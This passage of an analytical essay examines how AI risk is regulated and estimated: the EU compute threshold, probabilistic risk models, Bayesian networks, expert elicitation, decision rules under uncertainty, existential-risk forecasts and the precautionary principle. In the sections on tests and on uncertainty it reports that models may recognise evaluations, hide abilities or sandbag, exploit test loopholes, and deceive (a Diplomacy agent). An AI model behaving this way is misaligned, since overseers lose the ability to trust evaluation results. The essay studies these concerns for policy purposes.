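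The definition therefore depends on what the most advanced models can do, not on a fixed level of danger. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defends this by suggesting that society may adapt to more advanced models. Adaptation is plausible for some risks. If software companies use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, an old model's hacking skills become less dangerous. It is harder to see why people would be safer from a nerve agent than they were two years earlier.

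Falling prices could make the older capability more dangerous. The small company's model has about an eighth as many parameters as Llama, so each answer takes about an eighth of the computation. If a thousand attempts at a chemistry problem cost $300 with Llama, they would cost about $37 with the smaller model. Erben and colleagues also cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by about 35% a year, which would reduce the cost to about $20 after two years. A threshold based on training computation does not reflect these costs of using a model.

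### Why the Act still counts operations

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a company knows how much computation it will use before the model exists, when nobody can yet test the model's knowledge of, for example, chemistry. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers are sure they will cross the threshold by one to three weeks before the final training run begins. Large training runs usually take two to four months, so the AI Office has months to prepare before the model is finished.

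Test scores measure capability more directly than training compute does, but they come later and are easier to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test, but would find it harder to disguise 10,000 chips running for a month. Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that a model has, and Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

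Regulators could instead use the cost of training, which is easier for outsiders to understand. By a 2024 estimate, 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million. But companies would argue about whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and the threshold would need constant adjustment as chips became cheaper. Another study for the Commission's research centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. This would suit harms such as bias, which matter more as a model spreads, but a rarely used model could still help one person make a weapon.

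Erben and colleagues also answer a 2024 critique by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called the existing thresholds arbitrary and warned that they would soon be out of date. They agree that regulators should explain their reasoning openly, but think that a threshold of 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on what the rules are meant to achieve. They would use computation only to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close examination, and let the Commission designate smaller models that are dangerous. This is a sensible defence of the threshold as a first filter, but it doesn't support treating every model below the line as safe or every model above it as dangerous.

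The present threshold is a poor filter even for that purpose, because it catches too many models. Carey counted about 25 models above it in 2025. Forecasts in Erben and colleagues' study for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the AI Office's future workload was hard to predict. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

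The compute threshold could reasonably move in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since smaller models can now do what only large ones could before, but the AI Office's limited staff is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, the figure California and New York already use, and reviewing it twice a year. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below that threshold, along with many newer and more capable models. The AI Office would have fewer companies to supervise, but it would have to find the dangerous models below the threshold by itself.

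## Estimating probability and severity for frontier models

Neither the EU's list of high-risk uses nor its compute threshold requires companies to estimate how likely a harm is, but the Code of Practice does. Under Measure 3.3, a company that signs the Code must model each systemic risk by tracing how its AI could lead to real harm, and it must also estimate the size of the risk. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define them and that experts don't agree on what they are.

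According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code also lets a company express its estimate as a probability distribution, a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". One company could therefore report a 1–3% chance of damage between €100 million and €500 million, while another could write "probability: unlikely, impact: high". Outsiders could compare the first estimate with later events, but they would struggle to show that the second was wrong.

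### How nuclear engineers calculate risk

For decades, other industries have estimated risk numerically using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of the method's two main tools, fault trees and event trees, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to its possible causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear plant has two backup generators and each fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Suppose also that contaminated fuel stops both generators one time in 1,000. Either cause is enough to lose backup power, so engineers add the two probabilities and subtract the tiny chance that both occur, which gives about 0.0014, or one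 in 700. Cleaner fuel would therefore reduce the risk more than a third generator would.

An event tree works forward from a triggering event. Suppose the plant loses outside power once every ten years, backup power fails 0.0014 of the time, and one time in ten staff then fail to restore power before the core overheats. The estimated frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.1 per year, or about once every 70,000 years. Officials can compare this estimate with a safety limit.

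This method works only if engineers can list the ways a plant might fail and know how often each part breaks down. They can test a generator hundreds of times and collect records from many plants. Nobody can do the same for a frontier model. Jackson and colleagues explain that people use these models for too many purposes and in too many settings for anyone to list every failure in advance. A model's mistakes can also look like correct answers, and its developers can't fully see how it reached them. Deliberate misuse adds a further problem because, unlike a broken generator, a criminal who fails will try something else.

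### Multiplying uncertain steps

Researchers can still divide a path to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each. The table shows an example in which a criminal group uses a chatbot to attack a hospital with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. All the numbers are invented, and each probability applies only if the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Estimate | Three times the estimate |
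|---|---|---|
| The group gets round the chatbot's safeguards | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| It breaks into the hospital's network | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| It reaches the computers that hold patient records | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| It locks the files before staff notice | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The hospital can't restore the files from backups | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **All five steps** | **0.00036** | **0.08748** |

The original estimates give the group a chance of about one in 2,800. If the true probability of each of the five steps is three times higher, the chance is about one in 11. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of three when nobody has good data, but five such errors in the same direction change the result by a factor of 243 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If every estimate were three times too high instead, the true chance would be one in 675,000.

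The range of probability estimates matters more when the harm is severe. If criminals made 10,000 attempts a year and each success cost $5 million, the original estimates would imply $18 million in annual damage, and the higher ones about $4.4 billion. The number of attempts and the cost of each success are guesses too.

Errors in different directions partly cancel out. If each of the five estimates were independently and equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, there would be a 5 in 8 chance that the final figure was wrong by only a factor of three, and a 1 in 16 chance that it was wrong by the full factor of 243. But errors about AI are probably not independent. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at helping it avoid detection. An analyst who underrates the model will therefore underrate several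 steps at once.

### Estimates built from attack scenarios

The most developed proposal for frontier AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. For each scenario they calculate

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

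They first draw on past attacks to estimate these factors for a world in which attackers have no useful AI. They then choose a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular problem in it. The experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks a value from each range and multiplies the values together, which produces a spread of possible losses. A company might conclude, for example, with 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model reaches a certain score.

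Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the probability and severity of harm from AI misuse in nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The experts explained their reasoning, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then revised their figures. This was too slow and expensive to repeat, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

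The AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. These decreases may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original data supported and so left out some rare but very large losses. Phishing, in which attackers trick people with deceptive messages, showed the biggest increase. Neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, so this result depends almost entirely on the simulated experts' judgement.

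The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack. Their probability estimates were closer together, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1. Disagreement about quantities grew as the test problems became harder, so the experts were least certain about the most capable AI. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate. The simulated experts came close to the humans on probabilities but predicted a much smaller increase in total risk, in some cases less than a tenth as large.

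Structured discussion can reduce such problems, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also warns that experts may overrate a danger because of a recent, well-publicised failure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which ones they thought were wrong.

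### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the other leading proposal, which is to use a Bayesian network to map the whole system that produces a risk, including the defences. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each showing that one variable affects the probabilities of another. For example, a model's ability to work without supervision might affect how many targets a criminal can attack, and a hospital's security might affect how many of those attacks succeed. The last variable could be the overall level of risk, from "low" to "intolerable".

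The network's main advantage is that analysts can update it when they learn something new. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model can plan a complete attack on a company's computer network. A capable model passes their test 90% of the time, and an incapable one passes 10% of the time. Before the test, the chance that the model is capable and will pass is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, and the chance that it is incapable and will pass is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. If it passes, the probability that it is capable rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If it fails, that probability falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.72), or just under 3%. Software then recalculates every variable that depends on this one.

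The inputs include test results, reports of real attacks, academic research and expert opinion. Analysts can count a confident expert's judgement as a certain number of real observations, so that real data gradually outweigh it. Researchers already use such networks where data are scarce, for example to study ship collisions and accidents that spread through chemical plants.

Bayesian networks become hard to fill in as they grow. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences may need a separate probability for each of their 1,024 possible combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, even though attackers and defenders respond to each other. Some of the data are biased, since security companies may exaggerate the threats that their products address.

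Both proposals use Bayesian networks for their calculations. The main difference is that Murray and colleagues begin with particular attacks and have published estimates for nine of them, while the threshold proposal begins with the wider system and mostly sets out what a network would need. A less ambitious method, by Wisakanto and colleagues, sorts probability and severity into broad bands. This better reflects how little anyone knows, but if each band covered a factor of ten, a 243-fold error would still move a risk by two or three bands.

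### Why a test score is not a probability of harm

Both proposals rely on tests of what models can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of the problems in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, but a criminal using it wouldn't necessarily succeed 55% of the time. The score also doesn't measure how many criminals would try, whom they would attack, how good the victims' defences were or how much a successful attack would cost. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one were available to everyone and the other only to a few security companies.

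A test can also miss an ability. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will have later. Passing a test is therefore usually stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one. Small changes in a question's wording can also alter the results.

Tests can inform a decision even when they don't produce a probability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not need to know how many people would try to make such a weapon to see that extra protection was sensible.

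Uplift studies come closer to measuring risk. Researchers give some novices access to a model and measure how much better they do at a task, such as a hacking challenge, than novices without it. The result can replace a guess about one step in a scenario. But these studies are slow and need many participants, and researchers can't safely ask people to carry out the most dangerous tasks in full.

### Models that recognise tests

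Bengio and colleagues warn that as models get better at telling tests from real use, dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also report that models are exploiting loopholes in tests more often, so a model may score highly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use than if it had taken the test for real work. It may behave the same way in both settings, but the testers can't see what it would have done without the suspicion.

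In the earlier illustration, a failed test reduced the probability that the model could plan an attack from 20% to just under 3%, assuming a capable model would fail only 10% of the time. If a capable model sometimes recognised the test and hid its ability, so that it failed half the time, the same result would reduce the probability only to 12%. Analysts would also have to estimate how often models hide their abilities, which is difficult because a model that does this well leaves no sign of it.

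More realistic tests may help, as may evidence from outside the tests. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on 25 expert interviews, considers audits before release alongside monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Monitoring and investigations can show what a model does in real use, but a company gets that evidence only after people have started to rely on the model.

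### What 22 experts could not settle

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop for 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several people behind the two leading proposals helped to write the resulting paper, so its long list of unsolved problems comes partly from the proposals' own supporters.

The experts didn't agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, or on how detailed the diagrams should be. More detail makes a diagram look more realistic, but each new factor may be connected to all the others, and going from five factors to ten raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 45. Most current risk models assume that the factors are independent, which is rarely justified, according to the paper.

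Any set of scenarios also leaves some out, so their total risk may only be a lower bound on the model's risk. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough, because the missing scenarios might be the worst ones.

It is also unclear who should make the estimates. Few people understand both frontier AI and a field such as virology. Skilled general forecasters might replace some of these specialists, but nobody knows how well they would judge unfamiliar technical questions. AI systems are cheap and always available, but using them to estimate the risks of AI is circular, especially if future systems can recognise what the estimates are for.

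The hardest problem may be checking whether an estimate is right. Insurers can compare flood predictions with flood records, but the catastrophes that worry AI researchers haven't happened, and the point of the estimates is to prevent them. Cyberattacks are more common, but it's often unclear from reports whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use it, researchers will also have fewer attacks without AI for comparison. The experts suggested testing parts of a risk model separately, for example by comparing one step with the results of an uplift study.

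They came closest to agreement on using several risk models instead of looking for a single best one, much as weather forecasters combine predictions. If models with different assumptions produce similar estimates, analysts can be more confident in the result. This is sensible, but similar estimates are weaker evidence if all the models use the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

### Where the standard cycle breaks down

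Ziosi and colleagues examined each stage of the risk-management cycle and sorted its problems into three types: scientists disagree about what to do, frontier AI doesn't fit the standard method, or people broadly agree on good practice but don't follow it well enough.

Risk analysis, the stage that includes estimating probability and severity, has the deepest problems. Ziosi and colleagues list 11 problems at this stage, and only two are failures to apply agreed practice. Those two are too little independent outside assessment and too little monitoring after release. Five others come from scientific disagreement, such as how to design tests that remain valid as models improve. The remaining four come from a poor fit with standard methods, and they include the problem of combining test scores, incident reports and usage data in a single estimate.

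Planning is easier to improve, because half of its ten problems are matters of practice, such as failing to list foreseeable misuses or to involve the people a system might affect. Companies could improve on these without a scientific breakthrough. Identifying risks is harder, because records of past incidents are little help in anticipating events that have never happened.

Weaknesses in the analysis carry over to the later stages. A company evaluating its risks has to decide whether the total is acceptable, but there is no agreed way to add a risk of discrimination to a risk of biological attack. Companies also apply their own acceptance limits inconsistently, a problem that common standards could reduce. To reduce a risk, a company may train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but attackers can often recover that knowledge, and researchers don't yet know how to make the removal last.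 Documentation and incident reporting, by contrast, mainly need clearer rules and more consistent use.

These counts are only a rough guide to how difficult each stage is. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a short list may mean researchers have explored an area less, not that it works better.

### What rough estimates are good for

Murray and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because people have to write down how they think harm would happen. The hospital example assumes that criminals need to get round one company's safeguards. If they could download an equally capable model with no safeguards, that step would disappear, and better safeguards on the chatbot would do little to protect the hospital, though better backups would still help. An expert who knew about the downloadable model could spot this mistake in the table within seconds,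 but might not find it in a report with only a "moderate" rating for the risk.

Numerical estimates make mistakes easier to find later. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase losses from ransomware, almost any rise will seem to confirm it. If the company instead predicts a tenfold rise, it can compare that figure with actual losses and, if the prediction was wrong, look for the estimate that caused the error.

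People can also use rough numbers to rank safeguards when the total risk is very uncertain. Suppose one measure would halve the chance of getting round the chatbot's safeguards, and another would reduce by a quarter the chance of failing to restore the files. If criminals have no other route, the first measure halves the total risk and the second reduces it by a quarter, whether the total is one in 2,800 or one in 11. A hospital or an AI company could therefore choose between the measures without knowing which total was right. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several risk models, which may produce different estimates of the damage in dollars but the same answer about which safeguard helps most.

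Critics reply that people tend to forget how rough the numbers are. A figure such as 0.00036 looks like a measurement, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can seem more precise than the evidence supports. Publishing a range with every estimate would reduce this danger, although an executive may still remember only the middle figure.

The defence is convincing for choosing safeguards and deciding what to study next, but much weaker for deciding whether to release a model. A company might reasonably accept a one in 2,800 chance of a serious attack and refuse a one in 11 chance, so it needs either a better estimate or a way to decide that doesn't depend on an estimate.

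## Risk and uncertainty when the odds are unknown

An AI company may have to decide whether to release a model when nobody can say if the chance of a serious attack is one in 2,800 or one in 11. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this situation from ordinary risk in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A casino faces risk because it knows the odds of every spin of a roulette wheel, while someone who starts a kind of business nobody has tried before faces uncertainty. According to *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, Knight thought science could measure risk objectively, but people could assess uncertainty only through subjective estimates.

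### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, divides incomplete knowledge into four kinds. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains that the kinds differ in how much people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each. The table gives an AI example of each kind.

| | The odds are clear | The odds are unclear |
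|---|---|---|
| The outcomes are clear | Risk: a spam filter has blocked one genuine email in 1,000 for years and will probably do much the same next month. | Uncertainty: criminals might use a chatbot to lock a hospital's files. Anyone can describe the attack, but nobody knows how likely it is. |
| The outcomes are unclear or disputed | Ambiguity: a company knows how often its software ranks women below men, but people disagree about what a fair ranking would be. | Ignorance: a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. |

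A danger can move from one category to another as people learn more about it. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) describes an AI agent that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy and unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. Developers can't estimate the probability of behaviour they haven't imagined, but once they have seen it they can test for it. Research can also show that people know less than they thought. When testers found that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, for example, they had to trust their earlier results less.

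In debates about AI, "uncertainty" usually covers ignorance as well, so it can mean that people don't know the odds or that they don't know what might happen.

### The argument against risk control

Some critics argue that risk control is the wrong method for frontier models, or at least an inadequate one. Their case has three premises:

1. Controlling a risk requires a probability that someone can defend.
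2. Nobody has such probabilities for the new abilities of frontier models.
3. Officials who act as if they had them will concentrate on harms they can count and neglect the others.

Fry argues that calling something a risk implies that it has a probability and that people have some control over the future. Fry describes the possible catastrophes from frontier models as "unknown unknowns" and thinks it makes little sense to call them risks. To Fry, the AI Act's categories, such as "high risk", also seem to assume probabilities that nobody has calculated.

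Kolt, a legal scholar, supports the third premise, arguing that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss "black swans" because they seem improbable or are hard to quantify. The term comes from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling adds that the same calculation can give very different answers under different assumptions. Companies and campaigners therefore have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that produce the number they want.

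People who agree that the odds are unknown can still want opposite policies. Kolt wants governments to prepare for the worst. In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute argues that uncertainty is a reason not to regulate early. Howell's example is the rule that someone had to walk in front of early cars with a flag. Officials worried about speed and runaway horses, although an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for fast cars when it disappeared.

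### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a company has finished a model and can release it to everyone, release it only to customers it has vetted, or delay it for a year. The table shows the net benefit of each choice to society in millions of dollars, compared with delay. All the numbers are invented.

| | The model has no dangerous ability | The model has a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
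| Release to everyone | 100 | −1,000 |
| Release to vetted customers | 50 | −50 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 |

The usual method is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. If there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, the expected value of releasing the model to everyone is 0.99 × $100 million − 0.01 × $1,000 million, or $89 million. The expected value is $49 million for releasing it to vetted customers and zero for delaying it, so the company should release it to everyone.

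Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. At worst, the other two options lose $1 billion and $50 million, while delaying loses nothing, so under this rule the company should delay.

A third rule, minimax regret, measures how far each result falls short of the best the company could have achieved in the same circumstances. If the model proves harmless, a company that delayed has missed out on $100 million. If it proves dangerous, a company that released it to everyone is $1 billion worse off than if it had waited. A company that released it to vetted customers falls short by at most $50 million in either case. This is the smallest maximum shortfall of the three options, so the rule favours releasing the model to vetted customers.

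Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities, so people can make reasoned decisions without knowing the odds. But maximin ignores everything except the worst case. It would recommend delay even if a general release could bring a benefit of $10 billion and the worst possible loss were one dollar. The recommendation from minimax regret can depend on which options people consider. If they left out release to vetted customers, it would also recommend delay.

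Both rules also require a list of everything that might happen and an estimate of how bad each outcome would be. They can therefore help when people know the outcomes and lack only the odds, but they can't deal with ignorance, because a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of would be missing from the table.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Kolt draws on, thinks maximin is usually a poor guide to public policy but is useful when nobody can assign probabilities to the dangers. For AI, Kolt proposes a milder version in which governments still compare costs and benefits but give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

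### When a range is enough

An engineer might reply that a rough range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. In the example, releasing the model to everyone has the highest expected value if the chance of a dangerous ability is below 5%. Between 5% and 50%, releasing it to vetted customers is better, and above 50% the company should delay. Even if experts can only say that the chance is between 0.1% and 3%, the company can conclude that releasing the model to everyone is the best choice.

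In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk recommends starting with these thresholds, because people care about the probability of disaster mainly when it affects a particular decision. This is good advice, and it shows that the first premise is too strong, because risk control doesn't always need a precise probability.

The range of estimates must still fall on one side of the threshold to settle the decision. A range from one in 2,800 to one in 11 falls on both sides of 5%, so it wouldn't. If a general release of a dangerous model would cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold would fall from 5% to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Experts would then have to distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, which is very difficult for an event that has never happened. The critics' premise is therefore most convincing for catastrophes.

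### Can anyone estimate the odds of something new?

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they hold that even the risks of a new technology have probabilities. *Aging and wisdom* summarises the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility, in which people who don't know the objective odds use their own. On this view, every decision implies some odds. A company that accepts the table above and releases its model to everyone is acting as if the chance of danger were below 5%. It may as well state its estimate, so that others can challenge it.

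The Bayesian reply gives companies a good reason to be open about their beliefs, but it assumes that they are trying to maximise expected value. A company that used minimax regret to choose vetted customers may have no view on whether the chance is above 5%. Even when a choice implies a probability, that probability is not evidence that the choice was wise.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a food-safety paper, gives two reasons why an assessor may be unable to quantify an uncertainty. Either the question is poorly defined, or the assessor can't make any numerical judgement from the evidence available at the time. "Will AI damage democracy?" is poorly defined, but "Will criminals use a chatbot to lock the files of at least ten hospitals next year?" is clear enough that an expert could probably give a wide range of probabilities.

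Regulators can therefore get some estimates by asking better questions. The second premise is too broad if it covers every danger from a frontier model, since people can describe many of these dangers and give at least rough odds. It is true of dangers nobody has thought of, because nobody can write a question about them.

### The dispute over existential risk

The most heated argument about AI probabilities concerns existential risk, particularly the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of this risk.

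People can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, such as accidents involving similar drivers, but human extinction from AI has no close precedent. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use the theoretical relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. No comparable theory exists for advanced AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely.

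In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median for the general forecasters was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds. These figures are now old, but Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the lack of evidence behind any such figure.

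Forecasters' records on other questions don't show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only about one forecast in 100, and the average loss of accuracy on those forecasts is also small. Reliably showing which forecaster was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

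Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such estimates could justify drastic policies. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk implies enormous expected harm, which could seem to justify stopping AI development. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Some Bayesians were unconvinced by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) attributes it to a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. This is unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events but argue that P(doom) estimates are too poorly supported to justify government action.

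Defenders of forecasting also point out that words are even vaguer than numbers, and that numbers can show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But this example supports extinction forecasts less well, because wars, unlike human extinction, have many precedents, and the forecasters soon found out whether they were right.

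Putting a number on a risk doesn't guarantee clarity either. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and described herself as an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that.

A reader of their essay raised a more serious objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to make things worse. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

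Their essay treats the two sides differently because it puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. Someone who thinks the state's first duty is to prevent disasters could put the burden on the developers.

### Do numbers distort priorities?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives some support to the claim that officials neglect risks they can't measure. As Carey argued, its drafting favoured risks that engineers could measure over risks to fundamental rights. But the Code also makes companies assess loss of control, which is very hard to measure. California and New York wrote their frontier laws to address catastrophes that have never happened, so legislators can evidently take a danger seriously without a reliable estimate of it.

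Narayanan and Kapoor fear the opposite, that a guess about the probability of extinction will get too much attention. Both distortions are possible because an official may favour whichever danger has a numerical estimate.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known approach to serious dangers with unknown odds is the precautionary principle. It comes from environmental policy and has many versions. The most widely accepted is in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

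*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make germs more dangerous, calls the Rio version of the precautionary principle relatively weak because it doesn't clearly require much risk aversion. Applied to AI, the Rio version would let a government require safeguards against chatbots helping people make nerve agents before anyone had proved that chatbots could do so, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a company from releasing a chatbot.

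Strong versions of the precautionary principle are closer to maximin. Some also reverse the burden of proof, which *The Precautionary Principle for Shift-Work Research and Decision-Making* lists among the principle's common elements. Before releasing a chatbot, a company might then have to show that it couldn't help someone make a nerve agent. No test can rule out every harmful use of a general-purpose model, so a regulator who applied this requirement literally would never approve one.

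Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because there are risks on all sides. In a passage quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, he writes that the principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between." Suppose a new model could help doctors diagnose rare diseases but might also help terrorists. Either releasing or withholding it could lead to deaths. A rule against any choice that might cause serious harm would forbid both, as well as a limited release, which might do some of each kind of harm.

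The payoff table shows how people can avoid noticing this. Delay was the best choice under maximin because the table gave it a value of zero whatever happened. But if hospitals needed the model to find security flaws, and delay could expose them to $200 million in damage from attacks, releasing the model to vetted customers would have the least bad worst case.

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, replies that precaution should apply equally to every option, including doing nothing. It should lead regulators to gather more information and consider more alternatives, but need not result in a ban. Stirling admits that the principle favours health and the environment over commercial interests, but argues that ordinary risk assessment also depends on values, for example in deciding how much protection is enough.

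Other defenders limit what the precautionary principle is meant to do. A UNESCO expert group, in a report discussed in *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station*, said that the grounds for concern must be plausible and that the principle doesn't demand zero risk. The mathematician Saunders (2006), in *Precautionary Tools for Reshaping Environmental Policy*, agrees with critics that the principle isn't enough for making decisions, but says that nobody ever claimed it was.

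These replies successfully defend the weak version, but if precaution means comparing all the options carefully, it no longer helps regulators choose between them. Sunstein's objection still defeats a strong version that forbids any serious risk. A narrower rule against irreversible harm would be more useful, because some choices are easier to undo than others. A company that delays a model can release it next month, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even this rule has limits, because delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whom the model could have helped save.

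### Preparing for several possible futures

Governments can also look for policies that are useful whether the danger is large or small. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call this robustness. They favour early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want societies to become more resilient, meaning better able to limit damage when something goes wrong. Stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

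Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI take the possibility of enormous change more seriously but reach a partly similar conclusion. Their essay *Radical Optionality* (2026) assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, with effects nobody can yet predict. It recommends that governments start building the ability to respond now, because doing so takes years. People could support much of this work even if their estimates of the odds differed by a factor of 1,000.

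They would still disagree about policies that help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest cautiously encouraging open-weight models, which would spread power and help defenders, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. They acknowledge that openness could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Changing course would help much less if a dangerous model were already on thousands of computers.

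In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would gain only a few months, because open models are so close behind the best closed ones. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but think it needs a stronger case when a less restrictive option could address the same danger. They would rather governments spend money on protecting schools, hospitals and power grids. A few months could still be valuable if hospitals used them to repair their systems, so the case for a short delay depends partly on how people would use the time.

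## Acceptable risk and who sets it

Risk regulation has to allow some harm, because a regulator who accepted no risk would have to ban nearly everything. Somebody therefore has to decide how much harm to allow. A hospital that repairs its systems will still face some risk of attack, and most people will go on using it. Electricity kills people in Britain every year, but it also runs life-support machines, and nobody proposes to cut it off. Food producers may sell ham containing a few live *Listeria*.

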